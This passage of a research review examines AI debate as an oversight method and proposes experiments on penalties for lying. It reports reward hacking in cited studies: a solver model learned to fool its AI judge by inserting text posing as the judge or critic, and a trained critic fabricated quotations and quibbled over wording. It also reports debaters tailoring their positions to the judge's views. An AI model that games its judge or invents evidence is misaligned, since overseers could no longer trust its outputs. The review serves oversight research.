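| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points.

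In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those made without a critic, but only 16–31% of those made with one. These differences may explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't, but with only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis. It matters for any rule about exposed falsehoods, because a judge who repeats accusations without checking them will penalise true statements too.

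Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict without them in 94–99% of cases. But these debaters had nothing to gain from winning, and they could agree with each other, so the experiment did not test how well debate exposes a determined liar.

Training can reward debaters for fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for convincing a weaker AI judge that its answers to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Well past the halfway point of training, nearly all its answers contained text written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and the model's accuracy fell.

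The judge's verdicts stayed reliable when training included a critic whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers in place of a judge. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Accuracy then held up as training continued.

Kenton and colleagues also varied some of the rules:

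- **Length.** Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.
- **Instructions.** One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws. Another told it to make the best case against the solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way, because both earned more when the solver lost.
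- **A right of reply.** With the usual judge, letting the solver answer the critic brought no benefit. With a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, it kept verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy.

The result for instructions suggests that a rule against lying may fail if breaking it carries no penalty. When the judge was weakened and the solver had no right of reply, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solver. A system of certified quotations could have blocked this.

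### Whether winners believe what they say

In most of these experiments, "lying" means defending an answer that the experimenter knows is wrong, but the debater may not know it is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the models' beliefs before the debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and then asked reworded versions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated both sides of each question before a weaker AI judge.

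All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told which side each debater believed, it preferred those that went against the debater's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments.

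The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the persuasive advantage. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, debaters would win more often with the views they held, even if sincerity made no difference to their arguments. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether the judge became more accurate.

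Two other results matter for designing rules. When the debaters were told that the judge tended to disagree with their own view, they often chose to defend the judge's side. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. A test of a penalty for lying therefore has to balance the speaking order, or the advantage of speaking second could hide the penalty's effect.

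### Why a formal win is not evidence of truth

An experimenter can try to keep the judge's opinions out of the result by letting formal rules decide who won. Robinson and colleagues did this in 192 debates on their platform, PERSUASIO. Of these, 144 were between AI debaters, 36 were between a person and an AI debater, and 12 were between people. The 13 people were computer science students. The nine AI debaters were three models, each in a plain version, a version that split the work among several AI agents, and a version that could also look up stored arguments.

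The researchers then ranked the debaters by their wins, losses and draws under the formal rules, and separately by 9,702 judgements from 3,234 online readers, who compared four-turn excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive. The AI debaters took the top nine places with readers but ranged from second to fourteenth out of 22 under the formal rules. The readers' favourite, a version of GPT-4o with stored arguments, came thirteenth under the rules, and the student who came first under the rules was fifteenth with readers. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings.

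The results do not show that the formal winners were closer to the truth. The debates were all about the trade-offs of government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare, and neither side had a correct answer to defend. The ranking also partly measures reluctance to concede, because a debater who never concedes cannot lose on this platform. Karl could deny everything about the ferry and be sure of at least a draw, while an honest opponent who admitted that an objection was decisive would lose.

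The rankings are also hard to compare. The plain version of Mistral Medium came second under the formal rules without ever debating a person. Readers judged short excerpts, while the formal result covered whole debates. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They suggest a neutral adjudicator, so that debaters would no longer decide whether they had lost. To learn whether the rules favour truth, researchers would also need to use questions with known answers.

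### Experiments on penalties for lying

AI debate experiments often include rules about consistency. The instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat unanswered arguments as conceded and state that contradictions severely damage a debater's case. In the 2026 experiment on scientific misconceptions, Carro and colleagues required every debater to keep to one coherent line, so that the two sides could not move towards the same position in different words. Because these rules applied to every debate, their effect cannot be measured by comparison with debates that lacked them. A limited search found no AI debate experiment that varied a rule about contradictions, retractions or lies while holding everything else fixed.

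An older experiment with people did vary the penalty for lying. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, recruited 324 students to answer mathematics problems with two answer choices. For each problem, they picked two students at random as experts and showed them the right answer. Each expert then told the others "a" or "b". One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same amount for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which expert benefited from correct answers.

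The researchers then added one of several rules. Some rules fined an expert for every false statement. Others checked both statements, either every time or half the time, and silently replaced false ones with the right answer. The table shows how much each rule multiplied the odds of a true statement (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) compared with competition alone. The multipliers are calculated from the coefficients in the paper.

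| Added rule | Odds of a true statement |
|---|---|
| $1 fine for every lie | × 15 |
| $5 fine for every lie | × 35 |
| $15 fine for every lie | × 38 |
| Half of problems checked, no fine | × 1.2 (could be chance) |
| Half of problems checked, $1 fine if caught | × 14 |
| All problems checked, no fine | × 2.7 (could be chance) |
| All problems checked, $1 fine if caught | × 62 |

Checks alone did little to stop experts lying, but checks with a $1 fine worked well, even though an expert could gain about $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 listeners. Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant difference between the three fines and concluded that small penalties can work as well as large ones. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the fines are equally effective. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 for the $1 fine and from 4 to 370 for the $15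 fine.

The fines also helped the listeners choose correctly. Letting the experts exchange reasons helped too, although the expert who gained from wrong answers then lied every time. Arguments can therefore help a judge without making anyone more honest. The evidence on competition alone is less clear. According to the paper's summary, competition improved decisions, but in the main comparison it tended not to, and the benefit came from cases where both experts happened to tell the truth. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), a later paper, found that competing testimony alone did not bring less skilled listeners up to the level of skilled ones.

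This is good evidence that penalties deter lies, but it doesn't show whether they are fair. The experimenter knew every answer, so the fines did not depend on an opponent exposing a lie. The experts had also seen the answer, so none could make an honest mistake. This corresponds to an honest error rate of zero in the earlier penalty model, which is the case most favourable to strict penalties.

### A test of one rule

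A better experiment would include honest speakers who are sometimes wrong. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a speaker should lose for being the only one with an exposed falsehood. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers that judges often get wrong and informed debaters get right.
2. Ask the debaters for their own answers before assigning sides, and drop any question on which the debater who is meant to lie believes the false answer.
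3. In half of the debates, plant an error in the honest debater's evidence that does not change the right answer. Ruth's notes, for example, might say that the ferry left at six.
4. Assign debates at random to two groups, or arms, one with the penalty and one without. Use the same questions, time limits and instructions in both, and balance who speaks first and who defends which answer.
5. Tell the debaters which rule applies, and give each judge only one debate.
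6. Count how often the true side wins, and separately count how often honest speakers receive a penalty.

Because the experimenter planted Ruth's error, the experimenter knows that she believed her false statement, which a court cannot know. Human debaters should be told about the deception afterwards. The two counts in the last step can change independently. For example, two rules might both raise the true side's wins from 80% to 85%, while one penalises 2% of honest speakers and the other 12%. The experimenter should also count how many liars escape a penalty, since a rule that mostly catches planted errors is failing even if the judge usually reaches the right verdict despite it.

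The debaters have to know the rule in advance because it may change what they say. An experimenter could also show the same transcripts of past debates to two groups of judges and apply the penalty in only one group. This would isolate the penalty's effect on verdicts from any effect on the debaters.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then changed only the style of one side's arguments, making it more manipulative, for instance with more jargon. Among 369 readers, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so unselected rewrites would probably have less effect.

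**How many debates.** Small improvements take many debates to detect. If the true side wins a share p₁ of debates without the rule and p₂ with it, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 means a rule with no effect would appear to have one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real improvement of the stated size four times in five. For a rise from 80% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 debates per arm.

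| True side wins without the rule | With the rule | Debates per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 150 |
| 80% | 90% | 200 |
| 80% | 85% | 900 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,470 |
| 80% | 82% | 6,000 |

Existing experiments are much smaller. Carro and colleagues divided 507 human judges among five conditions. When they compared two forms of debate that differed only in the question asked afterwards, the plausible difference in accuracy ranged from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. That range is too wide to show whether there was a useful effect of five points.

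The figure of 900 assumes independent debates. If each arm held ten debates on each of its own 90 questions, and results on the same question had a correlation of 0.1, each arm would need 1.9 times as many debates, or about 1,700. Using the same questions in both arms avoids most of this increase.

With 900 debates per arm and errors planted in half of them, the experimenter has 450 chances per arm to see whether an honest mistake is penalised. If this happens 5% of the time, the estimated rate will be accurate to within about two percentage points. Testing whether planted errors reduce the rule's benefit by five points requires more debates, about 1,800 for each of the four combinations of rule and errors, or 7,200 in all.

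AI judges make such numbers practical, but debate has helped some AI judges and not others, so a rule meant for human judges must finally be tested with people. Recording their confidence is easy and useful. In Carro and colleagues' data, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, though only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. Combining several judges' verdicts by vote also helped, raising human accuracy from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

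### Signs that a rule is failing

A rule can make debates worse before the win rate shows it. An experimenter can read a sample of transcripts from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, and count the following:

| Sign | What to count | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Claims too vague for anyone to show false | The penalty is too large, or speakers overestimate it |
| Trivial accusations | Objections that would not change the answer even if they were right | Exposing any falsehood earns too much |
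| Early concession | Debates in which the true side gives up a claim it could have defended | Losing an exchange costs more than abandoning it |
| No concessions | Refuted claims that the speaker goes on defending | Admitting a mistake costs as much as being caught in a lie |
| Invented evidence | Quotations that do not appear in the source | Nobody is checking, or a false accusation carries no penalty |
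| Passive judges | Verdicts that repeat an accusation without testing it | The judge treats accusations as findings |

Some of these counts need careful interpretation. Ruth's admission that the ferry did not leave at six is a concession that a good rule should encourage, so the experimenter has to separate corrections of detail from concessions of the main claim. Hedging can also be honest when the speaker is unsure. Comparing the arms is more informative than either count alone.

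Several of these signs take time to appear. Early in training, Kenton and colleagues' critic often admitted that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it had learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. A test on untrained debaters would have missed both changes. An experimenter testing AI systems therefore needs to train debaters under each version of the rule and repeat the counts during training. People also learn to exploit rules, so human debaters should have several practice debates under the new rule before the counting starts.
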